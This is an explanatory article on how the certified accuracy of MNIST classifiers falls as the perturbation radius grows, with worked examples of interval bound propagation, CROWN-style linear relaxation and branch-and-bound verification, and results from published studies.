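# Certified accuracy of MNIST classifiers as the perturbation radius grows, and the effect of network width and depth

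## What is certified accuracy, and what does its curve against the radius show?

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a mathematical proof rules out any change of label under alterations up to a stated size. The measure is useful because neural networks can mislabel adversarial examples, images that differ from ordinary ones by an amount a person would hardly notice. Programs called attacks search for such images, but when one finds none, a better one may still succeed. A proof covers every alteration up to the stated size.

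The stated size is the perturbation radius, written ε. Certified accuracy can fall as ε grows for three reasons. The network may be easy to fool at that radius. The verifier, the program that looks for proofs, may fail to prove that the network is robust on an image even when it is. And at large enough radii, an allowed change can make images of two different digits identical, which limits the accuracy any network can reach. How much each reason contributes depends on the network's width, depth and training. Ordinary training uses only clean images, while certified training aims to produce networks for which proofs succeed.

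### The digits and the networks

MNIST, the usual dataset for testing small networks, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the network's input is a list of 784 numbers. Proving robustness takes time, so many papers check only the start of the test set. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) uses the first 100 images, so each image changes the result by one percentage point.

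A fully connected ReLU network passes the 784 numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the previous layer and adds a constant. It outputs the result if positive and zero otherwise, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The output layer has ten neurons and no ReLU, and the label is the digit whose neuron has the highest score. Width is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and depth is the number of layers.

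Papers abbreviate these sizes in forms such as "6×100", but the first number doesn't always count the same layers. *ERAN*, a public verification toolkit from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, includes a trained MNIST network labelled 6×100. It has 510 neurons, which makes five hidden layers of 100 and an output layer of ten. *VNN* (2023) uses networks from the same group but counts only hidden layers, so it lists the same design as 5×100. The toolkit's own labels are also inconsistent, since its 6×500 network has 3,000 neurons and therefore six full hidden layers.

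### The perturbation ball

An image's perturbation ball is the set of images within radius ε of it, and the ball's shape depends on how one measures distance. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel, so the ball contains every image in which each pixel has changed by at most ε. All 784 pixels may change at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK* that for an image of only two pixels, the ℓ∞ ball would be a square and the ℓ2 ball a circle.

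Radii in the two norms are not interchangeable. Changing each of the 784 pixels by ε gives an ℓ2 distance of √784 × ε, or 28ε, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains images up to 2.8 away in ℓ2. Most work on MNIST uses ℓ∞, and a radius given without a norm is an ℓ∞ radius.

The meaning of a radius depends on the pixel scale as well as the norm. Image files store grey levels from 0 to 255, and most papers divide by 255 so that black is 0 and white is 1. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani et al., 2016) kept the original scale and used ε = 20, which is about 0.078 on the 0-to-1 scale. The usual MNIST radii of 0.1 and 0.3 correspond to roughly 25 and 76 grey levels. Verifiers normally clip the ball to the range from 0 to 1 so that every perturbed image is still a valid image. A black background pixel can then only get lighter, while a mid-grey one can get lighter or darker.

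### Four accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly as they stand. Robust accuracy at ε is the share that the network labels correctly everywhere in the ball, whether or not anyone can prove it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, write it as

Acc(f, ε) = P{ f(X) = Y and f is ε-robust at X },

where f is the classifier, X an image, Y its true label, and "ε-robust" means that f gives the same label to every point within ε of X. At ε = 0 the ball contains only the image itself, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

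Robust accuracy is the quantity of interest and is often out of reach, so researchers bracket it. Attack accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly after a given attack has done its worst, bounds it from above. Certified accuracy bounds it from below. At every radius, then,

certified ≤ robust ≤ attack ≤ clean.

The first inequality holds because a correct proof exists only for images that are robust. This requires a verifier that never wrongly certifies an image, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) demonstrates that rounding errors can cause wrong certifications. The second holds because no attack can succeed on a robust image, though an attack may fail on an image that is not robust. The third holds because an image that the network misclassifies before the attack already counts as a failure.

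*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports all four accuracies for a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons and adversarial examples in its training data. Its clean accuracy was 95.98%. At ε = 0.1, accuracy fell to 90.97% under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the slope of the network's error while staying inside the ball. The paper's new verifier determined whether each test image was robust, giving an exact robust accuracy of 90.26%. An earlier verifier had certified only 84.59%. The attack therefore missed breakable images making up 0.71% of the test set, and the earlier verifier failed to certify robust images making up 5.67%.

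The bracket can also be so wide that it is nearly useless. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a larger convolutional network against PGD at ε = 0.3. Its attack accuracy at that radius was 93.83%, but they list its certified accuracy as about zero because the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a certified accuracy near zero does not by itself mean a network is fragile.

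Papers use different terms for these measures. Tjeng and colleagues call robust accuracy "adversarial accuracy", and Mao and colleagues define the term the same way but estimate it with attacks. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) calls certified accuracy "verified robust accuracy". Recent work on certified training, such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), tends to report clean, attack and certified accuracy. Robust accuracy lies somewhere between the last two.

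### Proved, broken and undecided images

Running an attack and a verifier at one radius sorts the correctly classified images into those the verifier proves robust, those the attack breaks, and those left undecided. The ETH Zurich SRI Lab gives counts for its ordinarily trained 6×100 network on the first 1,000 test images at ε = 0.026. The network classifies 960 correctly. Of these, the verifier proves 510 robust and the attack fails on 842, so 118 are broken and 332 are undecided. Certified accuracy is therefore 51.0%, and robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is between 51.0% and 84.2%.

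An undecided image may or may not be robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the term "false negatives" for robust images that a verifier fails to prove robust. An incomplete verifier can produce them however long it runs, while a complete verifier decides every image if it has enough time. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one.

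### The critical radius

So far the radius has been fixed. One can instead fix the image and ask how far the radius can grow before the label can change. The answer is the image's critical radius, the largest radius within which the label cannot change. Bastani and colleagues gave an early formal version, the infimum of the radii at which the network fails to be robust at that image, and Tjeng and colleagues call much the same quantity the minimum adversarial distortion. (One is the largest safe radius and the other the size of the smallest harmful change, so in theory they differ by a vanishing amount.)

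A misclassified image can also have a critical radius. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) computes such radii for a small MNIST network. These images still count as failures at every radius, including zero, because certified accuracy requires the prediction to be correct as well as stable.

Suppose a test set has N images, the network labels C of them correctly, and K of those C have a critical radius of at least ε. Robust accuracy is K/N, which is the same as (C/N) × (K/C). In words:

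robust accuracy at ε = clean accuracy × share of correctly classified images whose critical radius is at least ε.

The exact curve of robust accuracy against the radius ε starts at clean accuracy when ε = 0 and never rises, because raising ε can only remove images from the count K. The drop between two radii is the share of images whose critical radii lie between them, so a steep stretch means many images have critical radii in that range.

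The other curves are built the same way but use a different distance for each image. The attack-accuracy curve uses the smallest harmful change the attack finds. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, stress that this is never smaller than the true minimum, so the attack curve lies on or above the exact one. The certified-accuracy curve uses the largest radius the verifier can prove, which is never larger than the critical radius. An incomplete verifier might fail at 0.02 and succeed at 0.03, but the smaller ball lies inside the larger one, so the proof at 0.03 covers both radii. Defined this way, the certified-accuracy curve cannot rise either.

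### Ten images, worked through

Take ten images and invent the numbers. The network mislabels image A and labels the other nine correctly.

| Image | Proved up to | Critical radius | Attack succeeds from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | mislabelled | – |
| B | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| C | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| D | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| E | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| F | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
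| G | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| H | 0.021 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| I | 0.032 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| J | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.097 |

Counting down each column gives the three curves.

| ε | Certified | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.03 | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.04 | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.06 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
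| 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 0.03, five of the nine correctly classified images have a critical radius of at least 0.03, so robust accuracy is 90% × 5/9 = 50%. The verifier proves two images robust (I and J), the attack breaks three (B, C and D), and four stay undecided. Three of those four are robust. The fourth, E, is not, but the attack doesn't succeed on it until the radius reaches 0.031. Between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, certified accuracy falls from 80% to 40% while robust accuracy falls by 20 points, so half of the drop in certified accuracy is due to the verifier's limits.

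The denominator here is all ten images. Some papers leave out the misclassified ones, and ERAN prints its result as a ratio to the correctly classified images. That would exclude image A and raise robust accuracy at 0.03 from 50% to 56%. For the real 6×100 network above, the certified share would be 53.1% instead of 51.0%. Multiplying the figure for correctly classified images by clean accuracy on the same image set gives the figure for all images, so the difference grows with the error rate. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues studied twelve MNIST networks with test accuracies from 75.7% to 99.6%. For the weakest, a score of 100% on correctly classified images would be 75.7% on all images.

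Real critical radii are also less exact than invented ones. Bosman and colleagues searched 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, allowing an hour for each query. They recorded the largest radius the verifier proved robust below the smallest one at which it found an adversarial example. Across 2,301 pairs of image and network, a time-out or other error left a wider gap between those two radii in 61 cases. A curve built from the recorded values slightly underestimates the exact one.

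### One network's curve, or a line through several

A single radius gives one point on the curve, and two classifiers' curves can cross, so Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting the whole curve. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found such crossings on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Under attack at ε = 1/255, a network trained on adversarial examples had 38% error, and one trained on a provable bound had 43%. At 4/255, the first network did worse, with 68% error against 57%. Of the 22 conference papers on robustness they surveyed, 12 gave results for only one radius.

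Published tables invite another misreading, because the entries for different radii often belong to different networks. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact robust accuracy for four copies of one small convolutional design, each trained for the radius at which they tested it:

| Training and test radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 89.32% |
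| 0.3 | 88.60% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 51.02% |

A line through the last column declines smoothly, but none of the four networks follows it. The network trained for 0.4 starts at 73.87% on clean images, so its curve cannot reach the 89.32% in the second row. The table gives no result at 0.4 for the network trained for 0.1. Scionis and colleagues define the "defense frontier" as the highest robust accuracy that any model in a given set reaches at each radius, so every model's curve lies on or below it. A line through separately trained networks estimates such a frontier. It shows what a training method can achieve when the test radius is known in advance, but not how fast any one network's accuracy falls beyond the radius it was trained for.

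## How is one image certified, and why does the proof fail as the radius grows?

To certify an image, a verifier must prove that the correct digit keeps the highest score everywhere in the perturbation ball. For each of the nine other digits, the margin is the correct digit's score minus that digit's score. The label cannot change as long as all nine margins stay positive, so the verifier must determine how low each one can go within the ball.

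The verifier can complete the proof with a positive lower bound, a number that provably lies at or below the exact minimum. A negative lower bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Practical verifiers start with lower bounds that are quick to compute and use exact search only where those fail.

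### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and a single rival class:

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| h1 | ReLU(x1 + x2) |
| h2 | ReLU(x1 − x2) |
| h3 | ReLU(x2) |
| margin | 0.5h1 + 1.5h2 + 2h3 − 1 |

The "image" is the point (1, 0), and each input may change by up to ε in either direction. Unlike MNIST pixels, these inputs are not clipped to the range from 0 to 1. At (1, 0), h1 and h2 are 1, h3 is 0, and the margin is 1.

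This network is simple enough to solve exactly. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at least 1 − 2ε, so neither can be negative for ε up to 0.5, and the first two ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged. The margin then simplifies to 2x1 − x2 + 2ReLU(x2) − 1, which equals 2x1 + |x2| − 1. Its minimum is 1 − 2ε, at x1 = 1 − ε and x2 = 0, so the critical radius is 0.5. Real MNIST networks can't be simplified by hand like this, and the methods below differ in how close they get to the exact answer.

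### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron, one layer after another. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

new μ = Wμ + b and new r = |W|r,

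where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The absolute values are needed because each input can move in whichever direction does the most harm, so the contributions to the radius add up and never cancel. For the ReLU that follows, IBP applies the function to the two ends of the interval.

In the worked network the inputs have centres 1 and 0, and both have radius ε.

| Neuron | Centre before ReLU | Radius before ReLU | Interval after ReLU |
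|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 2ε | 1 − 2ε to 1 + 2ε |
| h2 | 1 | 2ε | 1 − 2ε to 1 + 2ε |
| h3 | 0 | ε | 0 to ε |

All three neurons have positive weights in the margin, so IBP sets each to its lowest value, which gives 0.5(1 − 2ε) + 1.5(1 − 2ε) + 0 − 1 = 1 − 4ε. This is positive only for ε below 0.25, half the critical radius.

The bound is loose because it combines values that cannot occur together. h1 reaches its minimum only when x2 is −ε, while h2 reaches its minimum only when x2 is +ε. IBP tracks only the range of each neuron, so it ignores that both depend on the same x2.

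A verifier's bound can be even looser if it bounds the two scores separately before subtracting them. Suppose the correct class has the score h1 + 1.5h2 + 2h3 and the rival has 0.5h1 + 1, which gives the same margin as before. The first score is at least 2.5 − 5ε and the second is at most 1.5 + ε, so the difference is at least 1 − 6ε, and the proof now fails once ε reaches about 0.167. The bound is looser because it takes h1 at its lowest in the first score and at its highest in the second. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last layer with the subtraction, so that each neuron appears only once.

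IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, so it is fast enough to run at every step of training.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs, so shared terms can cancel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a widely used version.

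CROWN begins with an interval for each neuron's weighted sum z before the ReLU, from a lowest value l to a highest value u. If l is at least zero, the neuron is always on and outputs z. If u is at most zero, the neuron is always off and outputs 0. Both kinds of neuron are called stable, and they need no approximation because their outputs are linear. If l is below zero and u is above it, the neuron is unstable, meaning it can be on for some perturbations and off for others.

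For an unstable neuron, CROWN encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, at z = l and z = u. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be chosen freely.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin, replacing each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. A replacement never raises the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound. CROWN then writes each z in terms of the layer before, collects the terms and repeats until only the inputs remain. To obtain l and u for a neuron in a later layer, it runs the same procedure with that neuron in place of the margin. The first layer's intervals are already exact because the pixels vary independently.

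In the worked network, h1 and h2 are stable up to ε = 0.5, so they are simply x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Only h3 is unstable, and its weight is positive, so αx2 takes its place:

margin ≥ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1.5(x1 − x2) + 2αx2 − 1 = 2x1 + (2α − 1)x2 − 1.

The x2 terms from h1 and h2 partly cancel, which cannot happen in IBP. With α = 1 the bound is 2x1 + x2 − 1, and its lowest value, at x1 = 1 − ε and x2 = −ε, is 1 − 3ε. With α = 0 the sign of the x2 term flips, and the lowest value is again 1 − 3ε. Either slope certifies the image for every ε below 1/3.

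The last step has a closed form for any network. If the substitution ends with the expression a·x + c, its minimum over the ball around the image x0 is

lower bound = a·x0 + c − ε‖a‖₁,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Here a is (2, 1) at slope 1, so the last term is 3ε. For an ℓ2 ball, the ordinary length of a replaces the sum.

For most networks, the formula is not linear in ε because its coefficients also change with ε. They depend on the lines around the unstable neurons, which depend on l and u, and these change with ε. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the largest provable radius by trial, raising ε after a success and lowering it after a failure. In the worked network, a and c happen to stay constant until ε = 0.5.

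CROWN takes more computation than IBP because it needs a backward pass for each hidden layer. For m layers of n neurons, the computation grows polynomially, in proportion to m²n³, whereas the computation for exact search can grow exponentially.

### Choosing the slopes

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct proof, but some give a tighter bound. CROWN picks the slope that minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is linear in α, so the minimum is at one end of the range. CROWN therefore uses slope 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and slope 0 otherwise.

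The smallest area doesn't guarantee the best margin. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). For h3 that slope is 0.5, which removes x2 from the bound. The bound becomes 2x1 − 1, and its minimum, 1 − 2ε, is the exact answer. Fast-Lin's rule is therefore better in this example, although Zhang and colleagues found CROWN's rule better on average on trained networks.

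In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tuned the slopes for each image instead of using a fixed rule. Their method, now known as α-CROWN, adjusts every α by gradient steps to improve the bound. In the worked network, the bound is 1 − (2 + |2α − 1|)ε, so the steps move α from 1 to 0.5. The verifier can stop at any step because the bound is valid even when the slope is not optimal.

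Before this, the usual way to get tighter bounds was linear programming, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints. A linear program can apply both extreme lower lines at once, requiring the neuron's output to be at least 0 and at least z, along with the upper line. These three lines form a triangle around the ReLU. Xu and colleagues explain that, for the same intervals l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the triangle. Tuning the slopes can also give a tighter bound than the linear program, because it tightens the intervals in earlier layers, which the linear program keeps fixed.

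The worked network is unusually easy because tuning one slope closes the whole gap. When an unstable neuron has a negative weight, the bound uses the upper line, whose slope can't be tuned. Removing the error from that line requires tighter intervals or a split.

### Splitting neurons

Branch and bound removes the approximation by treating the two states of an unstable neuron as separate cases. In the worked network, when x2 ≥ 0, h3 equals x2 and the margin is 2x1 + x2 − 1, whose lowest value in the ball is 1 − 2ε. When x2 < 0, h3 is 0 and the margin is 2x1 − x2 − 1, which also cannot fall below 1 − 2ε. The two cases cover the ball, so a single split gives the exact minimum margin.

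The split only helps if the calculation uses the condition that defines each case. Suppose the verifier replaces h3 with x2 in the first case but still lets x2 range from −ε to ε. The bound is then 1 − 3ε in both cases, so the split doesn't improve it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that ordinary bound propagation has this weakness.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, fixed it with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that brings the condition into the bound. In the case x2 ≥ 0, the method subtracts βx2 from the expression. Since x2 is not negative there, this can only lower the expression, so

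margin ≥ 2x1 + (1 − β)x2 − 1

is still valid. With β = 1 the x2 term disappears and the bound is 1 − 2ε, even if x2 formally ranges over the whole interval. In the other case, the method adds βx2 to the same effect. The verifier tunes the β values by gradient steps alongside the slopes, and the two letters give the current program, α,β-CROWN, its name.

If one split is not enough, the verifier splits another unstable neuron in each unproved case. A case is proved once its lower bound is positive, and the search ends if any case yields an adversarial example. U unstable neurons can produce up to 2^U cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 10³⁰ for 100.

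Many on-off combinations of unstable neurons are impossible. For ε between 0.5 and 1, all three neurons of the worked network are unstable, which gives eight combinations, but only four can occur. For example, h1 and h2 cannot both be off, because that would require x1 to be negative. Xu and colleagues showed that a verifier that never checks for impossible combinations may fail to reach a decision even after splitting every neuron. They checked with linear programming, but the β multipliers of Wang and colleagues can rule out many impossible combinations without it.

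Verifiers for images usually split neurons instead of pixels, because halving each of the 784 pixel ranges once would create 2^784 pieces. The order of the splits matters a great deal. One common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would raise the lower bound and picks the split with the largest estimate. Filtered smart branching takes the best few candidates from BaBSR and computes their bounds before choosing. Researchers are still working on better rules, for instance in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026).

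Mixed-integer programming carries out a similar search with a general-purpose solver. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron a variable s that must be 0 or 1, and describe its output y by four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, and y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

Setting s = 1 forces y = z, and s = 0 forces y = 0. Stable neurons need no such variable. The solver branches on the values of s and solves a linear program at each step. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints again describe the triangle relaxation. Tjeng and colleagues also drop any digit whose highest possible score is below another digit's lowest, which can leave fewer digits to check.

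The table collects the results for the worked network.

| Method | Lower bound | Certifies below | At ε = 0.2 | At ε = 0.3 | At ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, scores bounded separately | 1 − 6ε | 0.167 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| IBP, last layer merged | 1 − 4ε | 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Linear relaxation, slope 0 or 1 | 1 − 3ε | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Slope 0.5, or one split on h3 | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

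At ε = 0.4 the image is robust, and only the last row proves it.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The leading verifiers of 2026 combine these methods. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds with tuned slopes and then splits neurons. For smaller networks, it can pass the tightened intervals to a mixed-integer solver. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that rule out combinations the relaxation would allow.

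Much of the recent progress comes from running the search on graphics processors. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at once. Fully splitting 15 neurons already produces 32,768 cases, and parallel hardware doesn't stop this exponential growth, so reducing the number of cases matters more.

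*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of cases by improving the intervals of hidden neurons during the search. Earlier implementations computed those intervals only once, because recomputing them for every case was too slow. *Clip-and-Verify* uses the conditions from each split to shrink the input box, then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds over the smaller box. In the worked network, the condition x2 ≥ 0 would cut the range of x2 to between 0 and ε, which is enough for the exact answer. For one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while full recomputation could take 10 seconds. On some benchmarks the method removed up to 96% of the cases.

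Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its team built it in two months with an AI coding tool, using much the same techniques. A deliberately simple entry that runs an attack, CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits, proved the property in only 544 problems. This gap overstates how much splitting helps on typical images, because the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the problems that CROWN-style bounds could already prove.

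### What a larger radius does

As the radius grows, the true lowest margin falls or stays the same. In the worked network, it falls by 2 for each unit of ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.5. Beyond that radius, adversarial examples exist, so no verifier can correctly certify the image.

The computed bound usually fails earlier, because the approximation also gets worse. For a first-layer neuron, let μ be its weighted sum on the original image and ‖w‖₁ the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Over the ball, without clipping, the weighted sum ranges from μ − ε‖w‖₁ to μ + ε‖w‖₁, so the neuron becomes unstable once ε exceeds |μ|/‖w‖₁. Neurons h1 and h2 become unstable above 0.5, and h3 is unstable at any positive radius. Raising ε can only add to the unstable neurons in this layer.

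A larger radius also makes neurons that are already unstable harder to approximate. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). With r = ε‖w‖₁, this equals (r² − μ²)/(2r). For h1, the gap is zero at ε = 0.5, about 0.18 at 0.6 and 0.75 at 1. In later layers, the intervals also include error from earlier layers, so a verifier may treat stable neurons as unstable. Xiao and colleagues found that simple interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer of their MNIST networks by 128.5%.

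Because of these errors, the proof fails at some radii where the image is still robust. In the worked network, linear relaxation with slope 0 or 1 gives a bound that is ε below the true minimum, so the gap grows with the radius. Between radii of 1/3 and 1/2, the image is robust but the verifier cannot prove it. Above 1/2, the proof fails because the network misclassifies some perturbed image within the radius.

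Exact search could in principle close that range, but a larger radius also makes the search slower. Each extra unstable neuron can double the number of cases, and looser bounds mean that each case needs more splits before its bound turns positive. Tjeng and colleagues isolated the effect of looser bounds by keeping the network and the radius fixed. They verified an MNIST network trained to be certifiable at ε = 0.1. With intervals computed over the perturbation ball, the solver visited an average of 1.91 nodes of the search tree and took 0.08 seconds. When they computed the intervals over all valid images but still verified the same ball, the averages rose to 650 nodes and 56 seconds, and the solver ran out of time on 0.47% of the verification problems, up from none.

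Xiao and colleagues directly reduced the number of unstable neurons by penalising instability during training. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a strong penalty cut the number of unstable neurons to 16% of what it was without the penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. The number of unstable neurons therefore matters more for the search than the total number of neurons. They point out that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

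*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) tested the verifier ReluVal on a fixed network with 1,000 random MNIST test images. ReluVal proved 956 of them safe at a radius of 1 and 721 at a radius of 2. These radii must be in grey levels out of 255, because a radius of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale would include every possible image. At larger radii, the share proved safe dropped quickly towards zero and time-outs became more frequent.

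Attack results help to tell breakable images from merely unproved ones. Xiao and colleagues trained a separate network for each of three radii, with the milder version of their penalty, and allowed 120 seconds per image:

| Training and test radius | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.13% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |
| 0.2 | 93.14% | 89.79% | 1.13 s |
| 0.3 | 92.05% | 80.68% | 2.78 s |

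From the first row to the last, attack accuracy falls by 3 points and certified accuracy by almost 14. Some of the widening gap may be images for which the verifier found an adversarial example that the attack missed, and the rest are images on which the verifier timed out.

As of 2026, time limits still leave some checks undecided. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks trained to be certified on colour images. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, 2,994 of 60,000 checks (4.99%) were undecided. For one network design on CIFAR-10, the undecided share was 6.58% at a radius of 2/255 and 1.34% at 8/255. Each radius had its own network, so this doesn't contradict the pattern for a fixed network. Training for a larger radius can make a network easier to verify at that radius, although in this case clean accuracy fell from 83.54% to 57.19%.

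## What shape does the curve have for an ordinarily trained network?

For a small, fully connected MNIST network with ordinary training, certified accuracy usually stays nearly flat up to a radius of about 0.01. Most of the drop comes between 0.02 and 0.1, and little accuracy remains by 0.2. The most detailed evidence comes from twelve networks studied by Bosman and colleagues. They used a complete verifier, so their curves are close to exact robust accuracy and mostly reflect the networks' robustness rather than the verifier's limits.

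### The twelve-network study

The networks came from earlier research on verification. For each network, Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images of MNIST and kept those it labelled correctly. This gave 1,147 network-image pairs for the training images and 1,154 for the test images. For each pair, they used a branch-and-bound verifier to search the grid of 200 radii up to 0.399.

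The study used k-binary search, which runs k queries at once and divides the remaining range into k + 1 parts. An ordinary binary search tests the middle of the grid, discards half of it and repeats, so it stalls when the middle query times out. With k = 2, the first queries fall near 0.133 and 0.267. An adversarial example at 0.133 also settles the query at 0.267, so the program cancels the second query. A proof of robustness at 0.267 likewise settles the query at 0.133. On the training images, running two queries in parallel cut the average waiting time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds, and every k from 1 to 16 gave the same radii.

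Time and memory limits rarely left a gap between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest shown to be unsafe. For relu_4_1024, which has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, there was a gap on 19% of the test images, but the average distance between the two radii was only 0.003, compared with a grid step of 0.002. The whole search took 8,132 processor hours, nearly a year on a single core, so the study stopped at 100 images per set.

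### Curves that cross

The percentages in the study are shares of correctly classified images, so every curve starts at 100%. On the training images, 93% are certified for relu_4_1024 at a radius of 0.012, compared with 100% for "net", which has two hidden layers of 512 neurons. At 0.04 the order is reversed, with 66% for relu_4_1024 and 49% for net. The curves still cross if misclassified images count as failures. relu_4_1024 classifies 93 of the 100 images correctly and net classifies 99, so the certified shares of all images are about 86% for relu_4_1024 and 99% for net at 0.012, and 61% and 49% at 0.04.

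relu_4_1024 has higher certified accuracy than "nn", the least robust network, at every radius. It also has higher certified accuracy than net_256x6 at radii below 0.06, but lower from 0.08 onwards. A test at 0.012 alone, a common choice in earlier work, would miss this reversal.

### What a log-normal curve looks like

Bosman and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution was compatible with the critical radii of 11 of the 12 networks. The exception was net_256x4. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. The share of correctly classified images still robust at radius ε is then

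share(ε) = 1 − Φ( (ln ε − ln m) / s ),

where m is the median critical radius, s is the spread of the logarithms and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Such a curve starts flat, because a log-normal distribution puts almost no images near zero. It is steepest at m × exp(−s²), which is below the median m, and then flattens into a long tail. The distribution is symmetric in ratios, so as many images lie between m/2 and m as between m and 2m, but the second group is spread over twice the range. Two log-normal curves with different spreads cross exactly once, although the crossing may fall where both are close to 100% or to zero.

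The two published points for relu_4_1024 are enough to fix a log-normal. A share of 93% corresponds to −1.476 on the standard bell curve, and 66% corresponds to −0.412. The spread is the difference in log radius divided by the difference between these values:

s = (ln 0.04 − ln 0.012) / (1.476 − 0.412) ≈ 1.13.

The median is then 0.04 × exp(0.412 × 1.13), or about 0.064, and the formula leaves 35% of images robust at 0.1.

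For comparison, relu_9_200, which has eight hidden layers of 200 neurons, has critical radii with a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038 on the training images. A log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has the same median of 0.064 but a log-scale standard deviation of only 0.50.

| ε | relu_4_1024, fitted to two points | relu_9_200, fitted to mean and deviation |
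|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 99% |
| 0.04 | 66% | 83% |
| 0.06 | 52% | 55% |
| 0.08 | 42% | 32% |
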